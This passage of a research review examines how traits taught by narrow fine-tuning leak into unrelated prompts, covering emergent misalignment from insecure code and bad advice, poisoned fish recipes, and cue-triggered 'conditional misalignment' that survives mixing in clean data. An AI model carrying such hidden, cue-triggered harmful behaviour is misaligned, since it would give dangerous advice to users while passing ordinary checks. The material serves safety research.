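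The early changes may also be less specific than Talaei and colleagues suppose. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which studied colour preferences among other traits, found that broad changes shared by many traits came first and more specific ones followed. One broad change was a weaker preference for blue, the model's original favourite, which had an average probability of 88.5% among 30 colours. Preferences for related reddish colours could rise together early, and a related colour sometimes ended up ahead of the one the teacher preferred. This fits the idea that early changes follow a few strong patterns, but those patterns need not match the intended preference. An Italian-food model might first lose its old favourites or develop a preference for Mediterranean food in general.

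### Leakage and falling training loss

Steps are a poor measure of progress, because a step at a high learning rate changes a model more than one at a low rate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the training loss instead. They fine-tuned models with LoRA on narrow datasets such as risky financial advice, bad medical advice and insecure code, and had a judge score answers to unrelated questions from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). In most cases misalignment grew roughly with the logarithm of the falling loss. If $S$ is the harmlessness score and $L$ the loss on the training data, then

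$$S \approx a+b\log L$$

with $b$ positive. Each halving of the loss therefore costs about the same number of points, wherever it starts.

The relation between loss and misalignment didn't hold in every case. When Microsoft's Phi-4 was trained on risky financial advice, its loss fell quickly and then levelled off, so it gave little guidance about misalignment. Results for other combinations of model and data fluctuated around the trend.

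Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could reduce misalignment at the same loss. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several schedules and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better score. With 24 test questions, the advantage reached 19 points, but with 200 or more it never exceeded about 4, so most of the apparent advantage was probably noise. The correlation between loss and harmlessness was 0.75 on 320 questions about harmful subjects and 0.51 on 200 general questions. Loss is therefore a fairly good but far from perfect predictor of leakage for this model and dataset.

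A logarithmic relation could also make leakage seem to appear late. The part of the loss that concerns the choice of cuisine is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of an Italian answer. This part roughly halves when $p$ goes from 80% to 90%, again from 90% to 95%, and again from 95% to 97.5%. If the relation holds, each halving adds the same amount of leakage, even though the target rate rises by less each time.

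In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) observed this kind of delay with insecure code. They trained 12 open models for about 40 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps or so, and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. In the seven runs that ended with significantly more misalignment than the copy, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task (range 75% to 100%) by the last checkpoint before the difference became significant. A significance test can miss a small early rise, so misalignment may have begun some time before it became detectable.

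The delay depended heavily on the training task and the test questions. In models trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after they had learned only 38.6% of the task on average, probably because many of the test questions also concerned harm and safety. In two of the coding runs, answers to TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, got worse when the model had learned 5.9% of the task in one run and 0% in the other. A preference for Italian things might similarly appear in answers about holidays in Tuscany long before it appears in answers about tax law.

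Sometimes a trait seems to leak as soon as it is learned. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. As mentions became more common under that personality during training, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. This was reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others, so the two rates may rise differently in supervised fine-tuning.

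Low leakage after a short run may also be temporary. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a way to prevent emergent misalignment by penalising selected internal features during training. The method worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with further passes. Clean examples could likewise delay leakage without preventing it, and a single test at the end of each run wouldn't reveal the difference.

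### How undertraining can look like confinement

Suppose a developer has 2,000 food questions with Italian answers and trains a model on them for four passes in batches of 100. The developer then replaces three quarters of them with clean examples on other topics and trains a new model for four passes. The first two rows of the table show the results, and the other two show runs the developer didn't do. All the rates are invented.

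| Training set | Trait-bearing share | Steps | Showings of trait-bearing examples | Target rate | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 trait-bearing | 100% | 80 | 8,000 | 82% | 8% |
| 500 trait-bearing, 1,500 clean | 25% | 80 | 2,000 | 76% | 1% |
| 500 trait-bearing | 100% | 20 | 2,000 | 76% | 1% |
| 2,000 trait-bearing, 6,000 clean | 25% | 320 | 8,000 | 82% | 8% |

The clean examples had no effect on either rate, since training on the same 500 trait-bearing examples alone gives exactly the same results. Between the first two rows, leakage falls by seven eighths and the target rate by only six points, which looks like strong confinement and appears selective on the odds scale too. This difference arose because the model stopped training when the preference was nearly complete and the leakage had barely started. When the mixture includes all 2,000 trait-bearing examples, the leakage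 returns in full.

If the last row had instead shown 82% and 1%, the clean examples would have a much better claim to the credit.

### Controls for a ratio study

The developer's two runs had the same number of steps, so matching steps is clearly not enough. It is still necessary when a study adds clean examples, as Clarke and colleagues did. Matching the showings of trait-bearing examples deals with the problem in the table. The two are hard to match together. With $s$ steps, $B$ examples per batch and a trait-bearing share $f$, the number of showings is

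$$n=sBf$$

At a fixed batch size, halving the share of trait-bearing examples means either showing them half as many times in total or training for twice as many steps. Researchers can run both versions, or they can double the batch size and fill the extra places with clean examples. Doubling the batch size keeps the number of steps and the number of trait-bearing showings the same, but if the loss is averaged over the batch, each trait-bearing example has half its former weight.

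Testing at many points in a run makes the comparison easier. Souly and colleagues did this for their German-switching cue and aligned the checkpoints by the number of trait-bearing examples seen so far. A ratio study could plot leakage against the same count. However, many schedules lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so a checkpoint halfway through a long run is not equivalent to the end of a short one.

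Models shown trait-bearing examples equally often may not learn the trait equally well, so their target rates need to be matched too. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models of the same family had similar target rates. On held-out prompts, nearly all were within six points of the reference model. This makes their leakage rates easier to compare, although the adjustments introduce other differences between the models. Wang and colleagues compared two cake-baking models from this collection that both had a target rate of 71%, and one of them kept repeating itself in ordinary chat. Near 100%, models with equal target rates may also differ in how far they have been trained, because the loss can keep falling while the rate hardly changes. Comparing their loss on held-out trait-bearing examples would help in that case.

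A model trained only on clean examples is another useful control, since any fine-tuning can change a model's character. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B's traits shifted even after training on data meant to induce no particular trait. The shift was about half the size of the typical spillover from training on a different trait. Without this control, researchers studying mixing ratios could mistake general drift for leakage. The risk is probably smaller for naming Italian dishes than for a broad trait like agreeableness.

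Each ratio needs several runs with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples. Three of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code became significantly misaligned with one seed but not the other. The 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model did so with both, but its last checkpoint before detectable misalignment was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. Averages of a few runs can also vary a lot. Clarke and colleagues measured a target rate of 58.7% for one mixture, and 36.7% after regenerating the data and retraining with a slightly different setting. Szablewski and colleagues repeated training with three orderings of the data only for their cake-baking models, so small differences between their Italian-food models could be due to chance.

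## How clean examples change leakage into unrelated prompts

A narrow preference may leak very little even without clean examples, which leaves little leakage for them to reduce. Szablewski and colleagues taught small models three harmless traits, with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, and the traits almost never appeared in answers to general questions either way. Harmful advice and political slant spread much further. Clean examples removed nearly all of the measured leakage in some of those experiments, but only about half in others.

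### Three narrow traits that hardly leak

Besides the Italian-food and submarine traits, Szablewski and colleagues trained models on eight false facts about baking cakes. They trained each trait into two models with about a billion weights, OLMo-2-1B and Google's gemma-3-1b-it, using full fine-tuning and one pass through the data. Some models learned from ordinary questions and answers. Others learned from preference pairs, which train a model to favour an answer with the trait over a similar answer without it. A third group learned from synthetic documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that contained the trait. For each kind of data, they trained one model on trait-bearing examples alone and another on a mixture that was half trait-bearing and half clean. The clean examples were general chat or, for the documents, ordinary web text.

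Leakage averaged 0.14% across the trained models in the main results and never exceeded 1.0%. The rate for untrained models was 0.02%, which the researchers attribute to imperfect test prompts and mistakes by the judge. The table gives the results for Italian food.

| Model | Training data | Target rate, unmixed | Target rate, 50% mixture | Leakage, unmixed | Leakage, 50% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
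| OLMo | Questions and answers | 11.3% | 9.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| OLMo | Preference pairs | 14.5% | 12.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo | Documents | 11.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemma | Questions and answers | 12.9% | 10.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Gemma | Preference pairs | 9.2% | 11.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma | Documents | 14.7% | 11.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

In total, training without clean examples produced the preference in 16 of 6,000 general answers, and training with them produced it in 19 of 6,000. For the cake facts, the counts were five and six. A far lower trait-bearing share made no visible difference either. Szablewski and colleagues rewrote about 1.2% of the 378,301 preference pairs from OLMo's original training to favour Italian food, then repeated that stage of training. The resulting model had a target rate of 11.5%, and none of its 1,000 general answers showed the trait.

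The only hint that mixing reduced leakage comes from the submarine models trained on documents. In OLMo, leakage was 2.0% without clean examples and 1.0% with them. In Gemma, it was 1.8% without them and 1.6% with them. The OLMo gap is ten answers in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The researchers left these models out of their main results because a second model could often identify the OLMo versions' trait from their ordinary answers.

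Because the researchers deliberately matched the target rates, the study can't show whether clean examples weaken a trait, but the amounts of data they needed give some evidence. Seven pairs of models were trained on questions and answers, with the same learning rate within each pair. The mixed model was trained on 0.6 to 1.5 times as many trait-bearing examples as its unmixed partner, and the average ratio was almost exactly one. This suggests that the clean chat did little to slow learning, as one would expect if the number of trait-bearing examples matters more than their share. The exception was cake facts taught with preference pairs, where the mixed models were trained on 2.5 times as many trait-bearing examples in OLMo and 16 times as many in Gemma. However, the researchers were looking for matching rates, not the smallest sufficient dose.

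Leakage was low even without clean examples, partly because the Italian preference was mild. Training raised the target rate from about 3% to about 12%, a little over a fourfold rise in odds. Before training, one general answer in 2,000 had met the judge's criterion, and the same rise in odds would bring that to about 0.2%, close to what the trained models showed. So these low rates don't require a special mechanism tying the preference to food. Mildness can't be the whole explanation, however, because the submarine models that learned from questions and answers or preference pairs had target rates of 68% to 81% and leaked at most 0.4%.

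The criteria also meant that few general answers could count as leakage. The judge counted a submarine only if the answer also had a military setting, and the researchers had removed military prompts from the general set. A submarine in a bedtime story about the sea would not have counted, and neither would a new fondness for Italian films. The test could still detect leakage that met its criteria. When the researchers instructed untrained models to show the traits, up to 12.5% of general answers did.

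### Emergent misalignment at different mixing ratios

Traits that leak heavily provide a better test of clean examples. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested the most complete series of ratios in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. Every run included the same set of about 5,400 trait-bearing examples, each used once, with clean examples spread evenly among them. The clean examples were harmless requests with ordinary answers from WildGuardMix, a general instruction dataset.

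Their percentages give the amount of clean data added relative to the trait-bearing data, so adding 50% means adding about 2,700 clean examples, and trait-bearing examples still make up two thirds of the mixture. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. Each pair of figures in the table gives the leakage rate on general questions, then the target rate on held-out questions from the training domain.

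| Clean data added | Trait-bearing share | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Incoherent general answers, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.0% / 51.6% | 25.3% / 22.7% | 19.8% / 51.7% | 26.3% / 16.8% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 99% | 1.4% / 52.9% | 12.4% / 20.9% | 12.7% / 51.6% | 13.9% / 17.2% | 12.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.6% / 51.7% | 2.3% / 21.2% | 4.4% / 52.0% | 1.4% / 17.2% | 18.5% |
| 20% | 83% | 0.5% / 54.5% | 0.7% / 19.6% | 3.1% / 51.3% | 0.6% / 16.9% | 29.6% |
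| 50% | 67% | 0.2% / 52.2% | 0.6% / 21.7% | 0.5% / 50.8% | 0.4% / 16.4% | 26.4% |

Averaged over the four datasets, leakage fell from 18.8% to 0.4%, while the target rate went from 35.7% to 35.3%. About 54 clean examples nearly halved the leakage. Every model saw the trait-bearing examples equally often, so undertraining can't explain the drop. The trait looks confined to the target prompts when tested on these general questions, but clean examples may hide a trait on such questions that a cue would still bring out.

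Rising incoherence could hide some leakage, because incoherent answers can't count as misaligned. In the legal runs, the share of incoherent general answers rose from 14.5% with 1% clean data to 33.4% with 20%. But among coherent answers, the misaligned share still fell from 33% with no clean data to 1% with 20%. In the larger Qwen2.5-32B model, average leakage fell from 30.3% to 1.0% with 50% clean data, while incoherence stayed at 7% to 8%. Its target rate fell slightly, from 44.4% to 40.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 0.7% and 0.6% isn't meaningful, but leakage fell steeply on all four datasets at both model sizes.

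In a second series, clean examples make up more of the mixture. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad legal advice mixed with good advice on other subjects, such as careers and parenting. They report average alignment scores. A high score on legal questions means the model has mostly stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give.

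| Interleaving ratio | Alignment on general questions (0–100) | Alignment on legal questions (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 13.3 |
| 5% | 56 | 11 |
| 20% | 64 | 15 |
| 50% | 68 | 28 |
| 75% | 82 | 69 |

Clean examples improved general answers and barely affected the trait when they made up 20% or less of the mix. Between 50% and 75%, the legal score rose by 41 points and the general score by only 14, so the added clean examples were mostly weakening the trait. If the total number of examples stayed fixed, having fewer trait-bearing examples could explain part of this. The clean examples also asked for advice, much like the trait-bearing ones, which may have made it harder for the model to treat the two differently.

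### Political views that survive mixing

Clean examples were less effective against political slant. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. A judge then scored the model's answers to questions in ten other categories, including criminal justice and the environment, on a political scale from 0 to 1. On average, the right-leaning data moved these answers 0.186 to the right, and the left-leaning data 0.168 to the left. Answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely moved.

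Graham and colleagues then retrained both models on a 50% mixture with general assistant data. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, which remained statistically significant in all ten categories. The right-leaning model lost more of its shift, which was significant in only two categories. These figures cover only subjects other than economics, so on their own they don't show whether mixing confined the slant to economics or weakened it everywhere.

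The clean examples may explain the difference between left and right. Language models tend to lean left, and if the general assistant answers did too, they would have offset some of the rightward shift and reinforced some of the leftward one. This is only a guess, but an example that contains no economics can still carry a little of the trait.

Style alone can have a similar effect. GPT-4.1 became significantly more authoritarian on the political compass test, a questionnaire about political attitudes, after training on passages rewritten in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. The 848 passages came from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, and almost all of them were politically neutral after rewriting. When half of the passages kept their original wording, the shift was smaller but still present. The clean and trait-bearing examples came from the same essay, so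 the subject gave the model no cue for when to adopt the style.

### The piggyback hypothesis

Zhao and colleagues propose that training on bad legal advice affects answers about boredom because the trait becomes attached to text that every prompt shares. Before a chat model receives a user's question, software wraps the question in a template that usually includes a default system prompt, such as a sentence naming the model. This prefix appears before every question in training, and the loss doesn't specify which part of the prompt should trigger the trait. The model can therefore learn to give bad legal advice in response to the prefix as well as to the legal question. Since the same prefix precedes a question about boredom, it can trigger the trait there too.

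In a transformer, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the computations at the prefix are the same for every question. If training changes those computations, the change can affect every answer.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on models trained to give bad financial advice. They first replaced ten tokens in either the prefix or the user's question with similar tokens, and repeated this ten times for each test question. Changing the prefix raised Qwen-2.5-7B's average alignment score on general questions from 39.7 to 73.2, but the score was 36.7 after changes to the user's question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 40.8 to 65.5 after changes to the prefix and was 40.0 after changes to the question.

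An unusual prefix might disrupt a model for other reasons, so the researchers also ran a more direct test that left the prompt unchanged. A transformer stores vectors called keys and values at each position and uses them when processing later positions. They copied the original model's keys and values into the fine-tuned model at the prefix positions only. The general alignment score rose to 90.4 in Llama and 86.5 in Qwen, which is strong evidence that much of the leakage in these models passed through the prefix.

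In Llama, though, the same replacement also removed most of the intended bad advice on financial questions, raising the model's score there from 22.8 to 70.0. The effect was smaller in Qwen, which seems to have linked the bad advice more closely to finance.

The prefix doesn't always carry the trait. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the computations for the prefix did not restore alignment, but replacing those for the tokens after the question did. Misalignment still spread when the researchers trained Llama and Qwen-2.5 without a prefix, and the tokens after the question appeared to carry it. The claim that shared parts of the prompt can carry a trait therefore has better support than the narrower claim that the prefix does.

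The hypothesis could explain why so few clean examples reduce leakage so much. Each clean example has the same template as the trait-bearing ones, so a model that has tied harmful answers to the template will have a high loss on it. If the template were the only information in the prompt, the model could only lower its rate of harmful answers everywhere. But the prompt also contains the question, so the model can lower the loss on both kinds of example by tying the trait to legal or medical content instead. The steady target rates that Kaczér and colleagues found fit this account. The patching tests used models trained without clean examples, however, so they don't show whether mixing moves the trait out of the template.

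Zhao and colleagues also turned the hypothesis into a training method, which penalises changes to the keys and values at the prefix:

$$L=L_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left(\frac{\|k_t^{(l)}-k_{t,0}^{(l)}\|^2}{\|k_{t,0}^{(l)}\|^2}+\frac{\|v_t^{(l)}-v_{t,0}^{(l)}\|^2}{\|v_{t,0}^{(l)}\|^2}\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $T$ is the set of prefix positions, and $k_t^{(l)}$ and $v_t^{(l)}$ are the key and value at position $t$ in layer $l$ of $N$. The subscript 0 marks the keys and values before fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still change how it processes the question, so it has to learn the trait mainly through those changes.

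They compared this penalty with interleaving clean examples at a 20% ratio. For Llama trained on bad legal advice, the general alignment score was 85.6 with the penalty and 64.1 with interleaving. The penalty also weakened the intended trait more, with a legal score of 27.7 compared with 15.3 for interleaving. Across four models and four subjects, the penalty gave the higher general score in 13 of 16 comparisons. In two of the other three, interleaving had also suppressed much of the intended trait. The comparison used only one set of clean examples at one ratio, so a better-chosen set might narrow the gap.

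A rival account attributes the leakage to a persona, a general character that the model can adopt in any context. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of internal directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that already distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size had no effect. But it also eliminated the narrow trait instead of confining it. The two accounts are compatible, because the template could activate the persona. Graham and colleagues likewise suspect that their models adopt personas suggested by the data, though they say they don't yet know the mechanism.

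### Why the results differ

One difference is whether the trait depends on a topic or could fit any answer. A model needs a reason to discuss food before it can recommend cacio e pepe, but it can refuse almost any request. Zhao and colleagues trained one model to refuse financial questions and another to claim ignorance about legal ones, without clean examples. The refusals appeared in 91% of answers to off-topic questions and the claims of ignorance in 68%. These traits are as harmless as a preference for Italian food, and their training data covered an equally narrow subject. But they were also much stronger, appearing in every on-topic answer, so we can't attribute their high leakage entirely to their ability to fit any answer.

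Training a model to express a taste can also change its other attitudes. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 conversational questions about music, with answers that favoured country music, and the model's answers on unrelated subjects shifted to the political right. In another experiment, they trained it on accurate food-safety advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine, and its answers about architecture, weather and pet care became more credulous. Neither experiment mixed in clean data, but both show that training on a narrow subject can affect answers about unrelated ones.

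Political slant may have survived better than harmful advice because the clean examples didn't contradict it. Ordinary answers to general requests directly contradict a tendency to give harmful answers to general questions, but a helpful answer about formatting a spreadsheet doesn't contradict a left-leaning view of criminal justice. The amount of clean data doesn't explain the difference. Graham and colleagues, who studied political slant, used about 200 clean examples, one for each trait-bearing example. In the runs with 5% clean data, Kaczér and colleagues used about 270, one for every 20 trait-bearing examples, and cut average leakage by 88%.

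Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the idea that the content of the clean data matters. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B on bad legal advice, alone or with different kinds of clean data. Without clean data, the model scored 47.4 on general questions and 13.4 on legal ones. Good advice about cars raised the scores to 89.0 and 55.6, which greatly reduced leakage but also removed much of the trait. General instructions from the Alpaca dataset raised them to only 64.5 and 20.3. A mixture of good advice on several subjects gave a better balance, with scores of 77.1 and 26.9.

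Kaczér and colleagues favored clean examples on which misaligned models had a much higher loss than the original model, and removed refusals. With 5% clean data, this selection reduced leakage in the 7-billion-parameter model to between 0.3% and 1.5%, compared with 0.6% to 4.4% for randomly chosen examples. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it did better than random choice on two datasets and slightly worse on the other two.

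The studies probably disagree partly because they measure leakage differently. Kaczér and colleagues count answers below a threshold, while Graham and colleagues average a continuous score. As an invented example, suppose that alignment scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, that the original model averaged 90, and that clean examples raise the average after training from 50 to 70. The share of answers below 30 falls from 16% to about 2%, so leakage seems almost gone, but the average has regained only half of the 40 points it lost. This difference between measures may be one reason, along with differences in models and data, why Zhao and colleagues' average scores show a more modest benefit from interleaving than Kaczér and colleagues' misalignment rates.

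Existing tests of the Italian food preference check only for Italian food. A broader test would ask mixed and unmixed models about films, holidays and politics, and compare their answers with those from before training. This would show whether training in the preference also changes other attitudes, and whether mixing in ordinary chat removes those changes.

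## Leakage on prompts that resemble the training data

Mixing in clean examples can remove a trait from a model's answers to general questions but not from its answers to prompts that share a topic or format with the trait-bearing examples. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional misalignment" for harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a cue from the harmful training data.

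### Poisoned fish recipes

In their first experiment, Dubiński and colleagues built training sets of recipes in which 10%, 20% or 30% were harmful. Recipes for fish or seafood always included a dangerous ingredient, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and all other recipes were safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on these sets for one pass. Then they asked eight open questions unrelated to recipes, each in an ordinary version and a sea-themed version, and sampled 100 answers to each.

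GPT-4o trained on the 20% mixture gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The rate was 1.4% for a question about inviting historical figures to a seafood dinner. The model was as accurate on TruthfulQA as before fine-tuning, so a standard test of truthfulness would not have revealed the problem either.

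According to an appendix, GPT-4.1 already gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions at a 10% share, and the misalignment was more noticeable at 30%. The paper's main text nevertheless reports zero misalignment on ordinary questions at every share. Sea-themed questions still produced more misalignment than ordinary ones in both models at every share. The clean recipes therefore kept the trait out of answers to ordinary questions fairly well in GPT-4o and less well in GPT-4.1.

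These contrastive clean recipes contradict the rule "poison every recipe", but no example in the set contradicts the rule "behave badly whenever fish come up". Contradicting the second rule would require clean examples that mention fish outside recipes, such as a sensible answer about a fishing trip.

The fish may not be the whole explanation, though. In *ContextLift* (2026), Mai and Kaczér repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with 1,200 poisoned recipes and 4,800 safe ones. The model gave misaligned answers to 5.4% of ordinary questions and 17.8% of questions with a marine cue, but a sentence about cooking raised the rate to 25.3%. This is odd, because four fifths of the training recipes were safe. Perhaps the model sometimes responded to the cooking sentence with another poisoned recipe, which would be closer to the trained behaviour than to leakage.

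### Insecure code mixed with chat

In the second experiment, the clean examples had a completely different form. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, varied the share of code from 0% to 100%, and trained at least three models at each share. They asked the models the same eight questions with no system prompt, and again with one that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

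With no system prompt, the average rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and below 2.1% in GPT-4.1 for every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. With the code-like prompt, the rate was 22.3% in GPT-4o and 31.2% in GPT-4.1 at 20% insecure code, rising to 25.0% and 43.3% at 90%. Even training on a mixture with only 5% insecure code led to some misaligned answers with that prompt.

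Raising the share of code from 20% to 90% multiplied the amount of code per clean example many times, but raised the cued rate by only about a tenth in GPT-4o and two fifths in GPT-4.1. A learning curve that flattens early would produce this pattern, since the model would learn most of the conditional behaviour from a modest amount of code.

The clean chat reduced misalignment on code-like prompts, but much less than on ordinary ones. Earlier work cited by Dubiński and colleagues found that, without any clean data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that evoked code. With the clean chat, those rates were less than 0.4% and 25.0%, so the odds of misalignment fell at least sixtyfold on ordinary prompts and less than sixfold on code-like ones. The comparison is rough because the earlier work used different code-like prompts.

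Leakage also varies widely between questions, which the averages don't show. When asked what it would want if the user could grant it one wish, GPT-4o was most often misaligned at a middle share of code, and less often when the share was higher. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at the 20%, 50% and 90% shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. They have no detailed explanation for the pattern, but it means that lowering the trait-bearing share can worsen leakage on a particular prompt even when the average improves.

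Cues other than the exact system prompt also raised misalignment. Placing the question inside a web-application template or a fill-in-the-blank code template did so, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a smaller effect. The same pattern appeared in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which many real users might add.

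Smaller models may not behave this way. Mai and Kaczér found almost no effect when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 5% and 20% code mixtures. At most 2.4% of answers were misaligned under the coding prompt, about the same as without it. Even undiluted insecure code had little effect on this model, so there was little misalignment for the clean chat to hide.

### Clean training afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem late might train the finished model on clean examples instead of mixing them in from the start. Dubiński and colleagues tried this by taking models trained only on insecure code and then training them on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat.

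After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the code-like prompt, about ten times the rate on ordinary prompts. Across three models with 800 answers each, that is about ten misaligned answers compared with one on ordinary prompts, so the absolute difference is small. The rate under the code-like prompt is also far below the 22.3% that GPT-4o showed after training on the 20% mixture.

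This suggests that later clean training can remove much of the conditional behaviour as well as the unconditional kind, at least in GPT-4o. Some conditional behaviour remained in every model tested, including DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 examples. One GPT-4.1 model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions after the 10,000 examples but still gave a substantial number under the code-like prompt. Replacing the chat data with clean examples from the Alpaca dataset gave similar results.

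### Why the two rates come apart

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss both by shifting the model's general tendencies and by teaching it tendencies that depend on prompt features, such as a code template. Clean examples counteract the general shift but can leave the conditional tendencies in place.

Mai and Kaczér make this more precise by separating the situation that a prompt describes from the request it makes. In a set of bad medical advice, every trait-bearing prompt has both a medical situation and a medical request, while the general clean examples have neither. We can express their argument with a simple model of the log-odds $z$ of a harmful answer:

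$$z = a + b\,c + d\,t$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the prompt contains the situation and 0 otherwise, and $t$ is 1 if it contains the request and 0 otherwise. Training on the trait-bearing examples raises $a+b+d$, and training on the clean ones lowers $a$. A prompt that mentions a health problem and asks how to make money has $c=1$ and $t=0$, so the log-odds are $a+b$. No training example has this combination, so the loss doesn't determine how the effect is split between $b$ and $d$.

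Suppose, for illustration, that the trait appears in 95% of answers to medical requests and 0.25% of answers to ordinary prompts, so $z$ is about 3 for the medical requests and −6 for the ordinary prompts. Then $b$ and $d$ sum to 9. If they are equal, the trait appears in 18% of answers to prompts that only mention a health problem. If the situation accounts for a third of the total, the rate is 5%, and if it accounts for two thirds, the rate is 50%. All three models would get the same excellent scores on the target questions and on the ordinary ones.

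Adding more general clean examples lowers $a$ further but still doesn't determine the division between $a$ and $b$. Clean examples that contain the situation would determine it, because they act directly on $a+b$. When Mai and Kaczér added situation sentences from the training data to some of their clean examples, the cued rate fell steeply, which is good evidence for their account.

### The same test with bad advice

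Mai and Kaczér's main experiment used bad advice on security, law and medicine, from the same datasets in which Kaczér and colleagues had seen leakage fall almost to zero. They added one sentence about the user's situation, containing no request, before each of the eight general questions. For example, the security model's user mentioned changing the administrator passwords at work and then asked how to make a quick buck. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers without and with this cue.

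| Training set | Trait-bearing share | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 examples of bad advice | 100% | 36.0% / 63.4% | 37.7% / 69.5% | 34.4% / 75.3% |
| The same, plus 1,080 clean examples | 83% | 1.9% / 18.9% | 2.9% / 41.9% | 5.6% / 58.2% |
| 600 examples of bad advice, 5,400 clean | 10% | 2.1% / 11.5% | 2.4% / 16.9% | 1.7% / 22.0% |

Adding 1,080 clean examples to the medical set reduced misalignment by 84% on ordinary questions but only 23% on cued ones. For security, the reductions were 95% and 70%, respectively. The target rate on held-out requests for advice stayed above 93% in all three subjects. Testing only ordinary questions would have suggested that the trait was almost perfectly confined.

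At a 10% share, the cued rates were lower but still five to thirteen times the ordinary ones. These models were trained on 600 trait-bearing examples instead of 5,400, so weaker training may account for part of the improvement. Their target rates were still between 83% and 96%.

Adding any sentence to a question might disrupt a model's answers, so the researchers also tried matched sentences about everyday matters, such as reorganising recipe cards. With the 1,080 clean examples, these sentences gave misalignment rates of 1.1% for security, 1.7% for law and 11.7% for medicine. The subject of the cue therefore explains nearly all of the effect for security and law, and most of it for medicine.

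Another possible objection is that some cued prompts were requests for advice. A user who mentions a divorce and says they have had enough of their husband may well want legal help. When Mai and Kaczér excluded the prompts that a second model identified as ones that could be read this way, the cued rates after adding clean examples were still 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4%.

### A boundary without clean data

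Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, left out clean examples to test whether they create the gap between cued and ordinary rates, which they could do by showing the model where to behave well. Every training example contained harmful advice, and every prompt ended with an instruction to answer only within start and end tags. The harmful answers used the tags, so the cue was present throughout training.

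Saxena trained three models on each subject and asked the usual eight general questions with and without the instruction.

| Subject | Model | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Medicine | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Medicine | Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| Finance | Qwen 2.5 14B | 16.25% | 40.00% |
| Finance | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.75% | 21.25% |
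| Finance | Gemma 3 12B | 6.25% | 32.50% |
| Sports | Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.50% | 25.00% |
| Sports | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25% | 8.75% |
| Sports | Gemma 3 12B | 2.50% | 26.25% |

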